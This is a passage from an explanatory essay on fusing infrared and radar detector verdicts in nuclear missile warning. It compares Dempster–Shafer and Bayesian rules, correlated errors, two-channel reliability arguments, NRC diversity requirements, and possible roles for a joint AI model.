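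*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to dependent verdicts. The extended rule requires the correlations between the detectors' verdicts, separately for attacks and for harmless events. With many detectors, it also requires correlations among groups of three, four and more. When all the correlations are zero, it reduces to the original rule. Two detectors have only one correlation for attacks and one for harmless events. Correlation between false alarms makes joint false alarms more frequent and lowers the odds of an attack after two reports by the same factor. As calculated earlier, when each detector raises a false alarm in one of 1,000 harmless events, that factor is about 11 for a correlation of 0.01 and about 101 for a correlation of 0.1. The calculation is therefore simple for a warning system with two detectors,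 but engineers have to measure the correlations.

### Belief assigned to sets of hypotheses

Dempster–Shafer theory can represent evidence that is partly inconclusive. In ordinary probability, a 0.9 chance of attack implies a 0.1 chance of no attack. In Dempster–Shafer theory, each source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of hypotheses. An infrared detector could assign 0.9 to {attack} and 0.1 to {attack, no attack}. The 0.1 is the share that the detector's evidence doesn't assign to either outcome alone.

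The belief in a hypothesis is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it. Here "attack" has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, while "no attack" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.1.

This suits missile warning because it distinguishes a sensor that has no evidence from one that has evidence against an attack. If the missile is still below the radar's horizon, the radar detector assigns all its mass to {attack, no attack}. If the radar has searched the right part of the sky and found nothing, the detector can assign 0.9 to {no attack}.

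Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one with every mass from the other. Each product goes to the hypotheses that the two sets have in common. If the sets have none in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they add up to 1. If each source i puts a_i on attack, n_i on no attack and leaves d_i undecided, then

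κ = a₁n₂ + n₁a₂

a = (a₁a₂ + a₁d₂ + d₁a₂) / (1 − κ)

d = d₁d₂ / (1 − κ),

where κ is the conflict, and a and d are the combined masses for attack and undecided. Two detectors that each put 0.9 on attack have no conflict. The result is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99 for attack, with 0.01 undecided.

If the radar detector were only repeating the satellites' report, the same calculation would still give 0.99, and a third copy of the report would raise it to 0.999. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, explains that Dempster's rule requires distinct evidence, so that no item counts twice. He cites Dempster's example of evidence that is not distinct, the "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences". Two detectors trained on the same simulator seem to be a similar case.

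### Zadeh's objection

*A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) makes the best-known criticism of Dempster's rule, which concerns strong disagreement between sources rather than double counting. In its example, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 percent sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1 percent. Dempster's rule concludes with certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors allow.

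Something similar could happen in missile warning. Suppose an infrared detector assigns 0.99 to a missile and 0.01 to a space launch, while a radar detector assigns 0.99 to falling debris and 0.01 to a space launch. The conflict is 0.9999, and all the remaining mass goes to a space launch, even though each detector assigned it only 0.01.

According to *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for the R package dst, which does such calculations, Haenni showed in 2005 that the surprising result came more from how Zadeh had modelled the situation than from Dempster's rule. Zadeh's two doctors leave no room for being wrong. If engineers moved 10 percent of each detector's mass to "undecided", the combined masses would be about 0.47 for a missile, 0.47 for debris, 0.01 for a space launch and 0.05 undecided. That is a reasonable summary of two detectors that contradict each other.

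Dezert, Tchamova and Han disagree. They built an electronic circuit that physically combines two equally reliable sources with Zadeh's numbers, and they claim its output clearly invalidates Dempster's result. But a circuit tests only the combination method its designers built into it, so Haenni's reply seems stronger. Bayes' rule would also settle on the brain tumour if each doctor's evidence completely ruled out the other's diagnosis.

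In a warning system, high conflict is at least a sign that something is wrong, and software can alert the crew. Double counting occurs when the sources agree and the conflict is zero, so a conflict alarm cannot detect it.

### The cautious rule

Denœux proposed the cautious rule for combining sources that may overlap. A source that puts mass s on attack and leaves the rest undecided has a weight of 1 − s, so support of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1. When two sources each give support of 0.9, Dempster's rule multiplies their weights to get 0.01, or support of 0.99. The cautious rule takes the smaller weight, which is still 0.1, so the support stays at 0.9 however many copies of the same verdict are combined.

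The table shows what the two rules give when the infrared detector puts 0.9 on attack.

| Radar detector | Dempster's rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missile still below the horizon, all undecided | 0.90 attack, 0.10 undecided | Same |
| 0.9 on attack | 0.99 attack, 0.01 undecided | 0.90 attack, 0.10 undecided |
| 0.9 on no attack | 0.47 attack, 0.47 no attack, 0.05 undecided | Same |

The cautious rule avoids double counting, but under it a weaker second report never raises the belief. A warning system that used only this rule would therefore give the same result whether the radar had confirmed the attack or had not yet been able to observe it.

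The cautious rule also discards too much when the sources share only part of their evidence. Suppose the detectors share a piece of evidence with support 0.5. The infrared detector's own data add support of 0.8 and the radar's add 0.9, so the detectors report 0.90 and 0.95. Counting the shared evidence once and each detector's own data once gives the correct answer, 0.99, but engineers can do this only if they know what the detectors share. Dempster's rule gives 0.995 and the cautious rule gives 0.95. Dempster's rule therefore leaves half as much support missing as it should, and the cautious rule leaves five times as much.

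Denœux tested the rules by classifying simulated cases from ten measurements, nine of which were correlated with each other by 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Dempster's rule without the final scaling did better when the measurements were independent, and the cautious rule did better when they were not. A rule between the two had intermediate results in all three tests. Denœux also showed that engineers could fit the setting of such an in-between rule to examples, which would again require data on how the sources behave together. For estimates of a missile's position, a related method called covariance intersection combines two tracks when the correlation between their errors is unknown, but the result is less precise.

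### Neural networks that output beliefs

Engineers can train a network to produce Dempster–Shafer masses directly, a method called evidential deep learning. For each of K categories the network outputs an amount of evidence e, which cannot be negative. The belief in a category and the undecided mass are

belief = e / (total evidence + K)

undecided = K / (total evidence + K).

With two categories, 18 units of evidence for a launch and none against give a belief in a launch of 18/20 = 0.9 and an undecided mass of 0.1. A separate network can produce these values for each sensor, and Dempster's rule can then combine them for each event. Combining two such results gives a belief of 0.99, which corresponds to 198 units of evidence, although the two networks supplied only 36 in total.

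Usama and Jung (2026) built a system of this kind in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*. Using audio and text, it recognised emotions correctly 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.7 percent for the best rival. With severe noise added to the audio, it was right 71.2 percent of the time, while attention-based systems fell to 45.3 percent. Conflict between the inputs also helped to identify likely mistakes, and reviewing the most suspect 20 percent of cases would have caught 80 percent of the errors.

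Usama and Jung trained the fusion step together with the parts that produce the beliefs, so those parts have separate outputs but were not trained separately.

*Compass* (2026), a paper on detecting cracks, proves that under Dempster's rule every additional input with some evidence lowers the undecided mass, unless the conflict is total. This result could give designers false comfort. The theorem doesn't require the inputs to be independent, so a copy of an existing input lowers the undecided mass just as a new sensor would. A contradictory input also lowers it. In the table above, the undecided mass falls from 0.10 to 0.05 when the radar detector contradicts the satellites. A crew that saw only a falling uncertainty figure could mistake a disagreement for progress towards confirmation.

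*Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how copied inputs affect systems of this type. Adding up to four copies of existing inputs to four datasets reduced the average accuracy of four published methods by 7.5 to 35.7 percent. In a smaller test, one or two nearly duplicate inputs raised a model's confidence in one category by 4 to 6 percent while its accuracy fell slightly. That model averaged its outputs, so Dempster's rule did not cause the extra confidence.

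Their own method gives less weight to inputs whose evidence looks alike, and its accuracy fell by only 3.4 percent. It sets each discount by comparing one pair's difference with the differences among all pairs. Two sensors form only one pair, so the discount factor is always 1 and the method changes nothing. A more basic problem is that two good independent sensors should produce similar evidence during a real attack, so agreement on a single event can't show whether the second verdict confirms the first or copies it.

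### Whether the beliefs mean anything

Dempster's rule also needs sound masses, and researchers seriously doubt the ones that networks produce. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, concluded that evidential deep learning can work well in practice despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Later work has not solved the problem. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) finds that the uncertainty is highly sensitive to how designers generate, weight and regularise the evidence. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the method to study search results, treats the uncertainty as a heuristic and warns that training does not properly calibrate it.

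In *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that training rewards each network for being right but does not determine how much evidence a given degree of certainty should produce. This problem directly affects separate detectors. When they fed the same input features to branches of different depth, they got different uncertainties.

Suppose the infrared network produces 18 units of evidence for a launch and the radar network produces 18 against. Dempster's rule then assigns equal belief to each outcome. If the radar team had used a deeper network that produced 180 units from the same data, the result would be about 0.90 for no launch and 0.09 for a launch. The radar would then outweigh the satellites because of a design choice. Calibrating each detector on recorded events could reduce the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues instead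 add a router, a network that takes in all the inputs and sets the weight of each. This improved accuracy and calibration in their tests, but the sensors are no longer separate, because one trained component controls the influence of both.

Networks also usually use only part of Dempster–Shafer theory, putting mass on single categories and on "undecided" but not on groups of categories. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for making every input identify one category even when it can only narrow the choice.

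A plume can show that a rocket has been launched without showing whether it is an attack or a space launch. Suppose the infrared detector assigns 0.9 to {attack, space launch}, and the radar detector, tracking an object that will come down near America, assigns 0.9 to {attack, falling debris}. Dempster's rule then gives attack a belief of 0.81, although neither detector assigned any belief to attack alone. This is a sensible way to combine different physical evidence, but the result doesn't mean that two sensors separately confirmed an attack.

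### Two verdicts from one mistake

In the earlier example of the coasting rocket, two separately trained detectors had learned from the same simulator. They gave a harmless launch scores of 0.95 and 0.90, while a joint model gave it 0.97. If the detectors were trained on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, Bayes' rule combines their scores to 0.994 when the scores are assumed to be independent. Dempster's rule, applied to the same scores as support for an attack, gives 0.995. Late fusion would then give the harmless launch a higher score than the joint model did, because it would count the simulator's error twice.

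Detectors can make correlated errors even if they are kept separate until the last step. Chair and Varshney's rule and Dempster's rule assume independence, while the cautious rule avoids the assumption by giving no credit for agreement. Any rule between these extremes needs a measurement of how often the detectors fail together. In the earlier test with ten joint false alarms, the estimate was 10 percent, but the true figure could have been anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. That range would put the final odds for the detectors in the Bayesian example between about 1 to 50 and 1 to 180. Without such a measurement, the only odds engineers could defend after two matching reports would be 1 to 1,000, the same as for the satellites alone.

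An AND rule avoids these calculations because it produces a verdict instead of a probability. But an officer who takes "confirmed" to mean "almost certain" is still assuming that the two detectors' errors are independent.

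## Separate detectors or one joint model

A mathematical theorem favours the joint model. Let x stand for everything the satellites measure during an event and y for everything the radars measure. The likelihood ratio

Λ(x, y) = P(x, y | attack) / P(x, y | no attack)

compares how probable those measurements are in an attack and in a harmless event. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, concerns a test that reports an attack whenever Λ exceeds a threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more attacks. An AND rule is also a test based on x and y, but it first reduces them to two yes-or-no verdicts. It can therefore never beat the likelihood ratio, and it usually does worse.

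### How much an AND rule gives up

Suppose each detector turns its sensor's data into one score. The scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless events and 4.74 for attacks. At a threshold of 3.09, each detector catches 95 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the AND rule confirms about 90 percent of attacks and falsely confirms one harmless event in a million.

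For bell curves of equal width, Λ depends only on the sum of the two numbers. A rule that confirms an attack when the sum exceeds 6.72 has the same false-alarm rate but confirms 97.4 percent of attacks, leaving about a quarter as many unconfirmed. Most of the extra detections are attacks in which one sensor's evidence is strong and the other's falls just short of its threshold.

This counts against the AND rule more than against separate detectors. When the two sensors' data are independent given the truth, the joint ratio is the product of two separate ones:

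Λ(x, y) = Λ_S(x) × Λ_R(y).

Two separately trained detectors that passed on accurate likelihood ratios would then perform as well as the best possible joint test. A joint model can do better only if the sensors' data are dependent in a useful way, for example because a real missile's plume and echo lie on one path. A written rule can also check for a shared path.

The 90 percent figure also applies to a single missile. If a raid had three missiles and the misses were independent, the AND rule would confirm none of them in only about 1 in 1,000 raids. In practice, one cause, such as a radar blackout, could make the system miss many missiles at once, so the loss could still matter in a large raid.

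Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that missing an attack matters less to a country that is confident it can retaliate after a first strike. Seven extra percentage points of detection are therefore worth more to a country that depends on missiles in silos than to one with submarines hidden at sea.

### What the theorem assumes

The lemma holds when the probabilities in Λ are known exactly, but a trained model only estimates them. The numerator has to be estimated from simulated attacks, and the denominator has to be accurate for harmless events rarer than those in any archive. Horowitz and colleagues raise a similar problem with software that would predict a pre-emptive nuclear attack from intelligence. No data exist on reliable signs of such an attack, so a learning system could at best flag behaviour as unusual.

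Under the bell curves in the example, about one harmless event in a trillion gives an infrared number of 7. Suppose this estimate is wrong, and one harmless event in 10,000 is a sunlit cloud that gives exactly this number, while the radar number has the same distribution as for any harmless event. The table compares three rules.

| Rule for confirming an attack | Attacks confirmed | False confirmations per million harmless events, if the bell curves are right | Extra false confirmations per million from the clouds |
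|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers above 3.09 (AND rule) | 90.3% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum above 6.72 | 97.4% | 1 | 61 |
| Sum above 6.72 and both numbers above 2.33 | 96.6% | 0.9 | 1 |

The sum rule is the best test if the bell curves are right, but one very high infrared number can outweigh a radar that has detected nothing unusual. Such numbers hardly change the AND rule's performance, because the radar still blocks 999 of every 1,000 clouds.

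The third rule sets a minimum score for each sensor. About one harmless event in 100 exceeds a minimum of 2.33 by chance, so the radar blocks about 99 clouds in 100. The rule keeps most of the sum rule's extra detections and most of the AND rule's protection. Separate detectors can support it if they report their scores, but a joint model can do so only if it also produces a trustworthy score for each sensor.

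The lemma also ranks tests by their average error rates, and a test that is best on average can still fail on every event of one kind. The two-sensor rule is partly meant to keep a warning system safe when one whole sensor goes wrong.

### What testing can show

By the 3/n bound given earlier, testers need about 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm to support a claimed false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. At the 1979 rate of about 1,600 events a year, they could collect these in about two years. For a single joint model with a target of one false alarm in a million events, they would need three million harmless events.

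Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Even then, the test must include each kind of case as often as it occurs in real operation, and testers need a sound way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Random testing could not show that a joint model has a one-in-a-million failure rate.

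The large apparent advantage of separate detectors here depends on their errors being independent, and proving that takes as much data as testing the pair directly, as explained earlier. Unless testers can justify assuming independence, they can claim only that the pair is no worse than its better detector. They could make the same claim about a joint model after the same 3,000 events.

*Conservative bounds for the pfd* (probability of failure on demand) describes another approach for two separately developed programs. Assessors start with a deliberately pessimistic estimate for the pair and lower it as failure-free cases accumulate.

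Separate detectors give engineers more errors to study. In 100,000 recorded events, two detectors with false alarm rates of one in 1,000 would each raise about 100 false alarms. Engineers could find out what fooled each detector and whether the same kinds of event fooled both. A joint model that met its target would probably raise no false alarms on those events, so engineers would have no examples of what might fool it.

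### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby propose an argument that doesn't require two independent failure rates. It grew out of the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults.

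Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail. If B has no such fault, the pair never fails. If B does have one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The pair therefore fails only if A fails and B is faulty, which gives

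P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplication is valid here because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault, not the rate at which B fails. When A fails, the demand was probably difficult, so an ordinary second channel is more likely to fail too. But whether B contains a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a particular demand doesn't make a fault in B any more likely.

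The same derivation applies to false alarms under an AND rule. A false confirmation requires both detectors to raise a false alarm, so it can't happen if one of them never raises one. A warning system might pair a trained infrared detector with a short radar program that calculates where an object will come down.

Assessors may still have a reason to doubt both channels at once, such as a mistake in the requirements that both follow. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for all such causes, so that the bound becomes roughly

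C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' own estimates. They suggest that one in 100,000 is a plausible and cautious value for C, in line with a limit recommended for British civil nuclear systems. With P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the bound is two in 100,000. If the same values applied to missile warning, 1,600 events a year would produce about one false confirmation every 30 years.

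Improving the channels further would make little difference. If P_A and P_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Rushby describe an alternative that avoids this limit, with the slogan "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent sure that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90 percent sure of the same for p_B, can be 85 percent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

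*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". It is still hard to judge how likely a program is to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody had experience of assigning such probabilities, and they chose a cautious value for their example.

### When a faultless check is still wrong

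A program can work as designed and still fail because its designers chose a poor sign of the problem they wanted to detect. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an American Airlines Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. An onboard monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

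The simple radar program could fail in the same way. In the earlier example of the coasting rocket, it would correctly calculate that the payload was heading for the sea near the American coast and report a threat. If one harmless event in 10,000 were such a launch, and the infrared detector mistook half of these launches for attacks, this would add 50 false confirmations per million events to the 20 in the Littlewood and Rushby calculation. How well a check matches the event it stands for varies from case to case, so they treat it as a matter of reliability, which the probability of perfection doesn't cover.

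Missile warning also lacks the safe state that a reactor has. Shutting down a reactor by mistake is costly but rarely dangerous, whereas a warning crew's false confirmation or failure to confirm a real attack could be disastrous. Littlewood and Rushby think that letting either channel act alone best suits systems with a safe state. Withholding confirmation comes closest to a safe state for a country whose forces can survive a first strike.

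### What separation requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has worked on this problem for decades. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviews of digital controls, lists three things that make supposedly redundant systems vulnerable to a common-cause failure: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies or unintended interactions, especially where systems are connected or share resources.

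An infrared detector and a radar detector made by one contractor could easily have all three. The table lists what each detector would need for itself, based on the shared errors described in earlier sections.

| Separate for each detector | Shared error that this prevents |
|---|---|
| Recordings and labels | One sensor's mistake becomes part of the other's training data |
| Simulator, built from different estimates | One wrong assumption about foreign missiles misleads both detectors |
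| Team and written requirements | Both detectors follow the same misreading of the task |
| Code, including the program that prepares the raw data | One bug distorts both data streams |
| Threshold | Relaxing the standard for one sensor relaxes it for both |
| Computers and data lines | One faulty part corrupts both reports |
| Release date | One update introduces a new flaw into both detectors on the same day |

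Separation costs money because the teams duplicate work, and it reduces accuracy because each detector learns from fewer examples. A military under budget pressure would probably begin by sharing what looks most wasteful to duplicate, such as the simulator and the data-preparation code, which are also among the most likely sources of shared errors. Keeping teams apart does not by itself prevent shared errors, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs.

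The wording on the detectors' displays also matters. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the Soviet system in 1983 showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only a flash. Displaying "flash" instead would reduce the risk of automation bias but add a step for the officer. If the infrared display reports a flash and the radar display reports an object on a path towards North America, the officer can see that these are two different measurements. If both report "launch", it is harder to tell whether the second is new evidence.

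### Whether shared simulators and doctrine undo the separation

Two teams working for one military would probably share intelligence estimates and assumptions about how an enemy would attack, so a critic could fairly say that their detectors are not independent in practice.

The earlier calculation for a shared cause gives a rough test of this objection. If shared assumptions cause 1 percent of each detector's false alarms, the AND rule produces about 11 false confirmations per million harmless events instead of one. The satellites alone would produce 1,000 false alarms, so the second detector still prevents about 99 percent of them.

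A joint model built on the same assumptions would make the same errors, as well as any caused by its shared parameters. The objection is therefore a good reason to place less trust in agreement between detectors, but not to prefer a joint model. With shared errors, two matching reports in the earlier Bayesian example would raise the odds of an attack only to about 1 to 11, instead of about even.

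Doctrine's influence is harder to test for than a simulator's because doctrine affects what people record. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Cold War Soviet computer program meant to warn leaders when the United States was close to decisive military superiority. The many intelligence officers who supplied its data tended to submit information that fitted the leadership's belief that the United States wanted to be able to strike first. The program's assessments then strengthened that belief.

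Shared doctrine can cause missed attacks as well as false alarms. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than five missiles. Two detectors trained only on simulated mass raids might both miss a small attack for the same reason. The best protection is for at least one detector to depend as little as possible on assumptions about the enemy. A radar program that only calculates paths needs no such assumptions, though whoever decides which paths count as a threat still has to make some.

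### What other industries require

American reactor rules contain something close to the two-sensor rule. They require two independent systems with different design principles for controlling the nuclear reaction, and one of them must use control rods. For protection systems, which decide when to shut the reactor down, the rules call for different functions, or different components and principles of operation, "to the extent practical".

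Digital controls led the NRC to adopt a more detailed policy, which has four parts:

- The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough diversity and enough layers of defence to cope with a common-cause failure in its software.
- The applicant must analyse each such failure, using realistic assumptions, estimates of risk, or both.
- The applicant must show that the failure is reasonably preventable, that other measures would limit its effects, or that it poses no significant risk. Otherwise the plant needs a different means of doing the same job or another one that deals with the failure.
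- The control room must have displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to affect, unless the applicant proposes an alternative that is equally safe.

The last requirement resembles the direct sensor feeds that let officers check NORAD's faulty messages in June 1980. A fused system that kept such a feed, with its own display software, would have something like the NRC's independent display.

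The NRC also treats a false activation as a possible starting point for an accident. A false confirmation of an attack is the same kind of failure. NRC reviewers hold connected systems to the standard that applies to the most important one. By that principle, a fusion tool built for intelligence work would have to meet the standard for nuclear warning if it fed the warning centre.

The reactor rules leave room for judgement. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners approved, with edits, a staff proposal to let applicants argue from estimates of risk, which could allow a plant to do without a separate automatic system. One of the NRC's reference reports contains a method of scoring how diverse a system is, but the guidance warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the sole basis for a design.

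Littlewood and Rushby say that aviation's target for a failure that would cause a catastrophe is about one in a billion flight hours. They derive it from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail dangerously in ten ways, each of those failures has to be rarer than one in a billion hours for the fleet to expect none.

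No test can demonstrate such a rate. The aircraft guidelines in force in 2012 therefore let designers meet the highest level of assurance by combining a complex channel of moderate assurance with a monitor that met the highest level. Airbus has also used different software in the separate channels of its flight controls for decades. Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in these systems, but they add that this experience doesn't easily support a numerical claim about reliability.

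Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that the NRC compared its approach with guidance from other high-consequence industries, including material from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and a chemical-industry safety centre. Most used diversity in comparable ways to deal with common-cause failure. Under the NRC's policy, an applicant who relies on a diverse system must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it. The self-driving car design described earlier makes a stronger assumption, because multiplying the failure rates of its camera and radar subsystems treats their failures as independent.

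None of these rules was written for trained models or missile warning, but they all require the designer to justify a claim of independence rather than assume it.

### Using both

Designers can run a joint model alongside two separate detectors. The main question is whether the model's output can replace a report from one of the sensors. The table compares four roles for the model, with an AND rule on the separate detectors as the starting point.

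| Role of the joint model | Effect on false confirmations | Effect on unconfirmed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the tracks after both detectors have reported | None, if a written rule matches the reports | None |
| Gives a third opinion that doesn't count as a vote | None directly, but may influence the crew | May fall, if the opinion prompts a closer look |
| Has one of three votes, with two needed | Can rise almost to the rate of one sensor | Falls |
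| Can block a confirmation but never add one | Can only fall | Can only rise |

Tracking looks like the safest role for a joint model. Once both detectors have reported a missile, the model can use the plume and the radar echoes to estimate the missile's path and likely target more accurately than it could from either sensor alone. An error in the path could still mislead a commander about the target. The combined track should never feed back into either detector, and a person or a written rule should decide whether the two reports refer to the same object.

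*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists conditions that make an application of AI less risky in a nuclear setting, and tracking a missile meets more of them than confirming an attack. The system can keep working without the tracker because the two detectors have already reported. Engineers can also check the tracker's estimates against test launches whose true paths they know. There are no real attacks on which to test a model that confirms them, and people have only minutes to review its output.

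Using the joint model's score alongside the two detectors could recover some of the attacks that the AND rule leaves unconfirmed. If neither detector reports an attack but the joint score is high, perhaps because a faint plume and a faint echo share a path, the crew can concentrate the radar on that part of the sky. But the score should not count toward confirmation. If the joint model relies mostly on infrared and repeats nine out of ten of the infrared detector's false alarms, a two-out-of-three rule would falsely confirm about 900 harmless events per million, even if the radar detected nothing.

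A joint model that can only block confirmations can't create a false one, but it can leave more real attacks unconfirmed. If two separate detectors each miss 5 percent of attacks independently and the joint model misses 2.6 percent, the system fails to confirm between 9.75 and about 12.4 percent, depending on how much the joint model's misses overlap with the detectors'. Horowitz and colleagues note that deliberately altered data can make neural networks misidentify their inputs with high confidence. An enemy who worked out how to trigger the block could hide an attack, so marking a confirmation as disputed would be better than removing it.

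An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows what can happen when one system is able to block another's warning. Littlewood and Rushby describe how two of its four engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was faulty but still counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

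Another mixture, based on the Littlewood and Rushby argument, would use a learned detector for one sensor and a physics-based program for the other. Radar seems better suited to the physics-based program, because a missile follows well-known laws of motion once its engines stop, and a short program can apply them without any examples of attacks. Telling a plume from sunlight is more of a pattern-recognition problem, and a model can learn from the many real launches the satellites have recorded.

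Horowitz and colleagues observe that rule-based systems often improve reliability in predictable settings but perform poorly in unfamiliar ones. The two kinds of detector would therefore have different weaknesses and be less likely to make the same errors, but designers would give up some accuracy. A radar detector trained on years of tracks correctly rated the coasting rocket in the earlier example as unlikely to be a threat, while a program that only calculated its path would have reported one. But engineers can check such a program line by line, which they can't do with a trained model.

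### An algorithm that argues for a false alarm

Sankaran thinks that AI might only slightly improve the speed and quality of the existing warning system, and that an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alert is false would be more useful. It would learn from past false alerts and failures of warning systems, examine an alert from perspectives other than the technical data, and help officers who feared starting a war by mistake. His examples of people who showed restraint without such help include Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American air force general who chose not to raise readiness during a 1983 NATO nuclear exercise, when parts of the Soviet forces were moving to a higher alert.

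The proposal fits the two-sensor rule well, because the algorithm could support restraint but never confirm an attack. Its training data are a serious weakness, because only a few false alerts have been grave enough to resemble an attack, and engineers have corrected the causes of some of them. An algorithm trained only on false alerts would also have no examples of real attacks, so it could learn to classify every alert as false.

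The value of the algorithm's advice that an alarm is false depends on how often it would give the same advice during an attack. Suppose the odds of an attack are even after both detectors have reported, and the algorithm labels the alarm false in 90 percent of harmless cases. If it would also label the alarm false in half of real attacks, its advice lowers the odds only to 1 to 1.8, or a 36 percent chance of attack. If it would make that mistake in 1 percent of real attacks, the odds fall to 1 to 90. Nobody can measure this error rate except by simulation. The algorithm should also use information that neither detector has, such as launch schedules, since otherwise it would mostly repeat their errors.

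### Keeping the detectors separate over time

Two detectors that are separate when they enter service can gradually become linked. A contractor may move both onto one computer, or a team short of examples may borrow the other team's archive. The NRC warns that digital upgrades can connect functions that were previously in separate equipment, and its reviewers ask whether a change reduces the independence the original design relied on.

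In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams similarly calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but she doubts that either assumption still holds. She also argues that keeping a human in control is not enough if that person relies on AI-generated assessments.

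A review of a warning system could start by checking each item in the table of separate items above against the equipment in service. It could also count how often both detectors raised a false alarm on the same event, and repeat the count after every release. The reviewers would need access to secret records of false alarms, so the public might never see the result.
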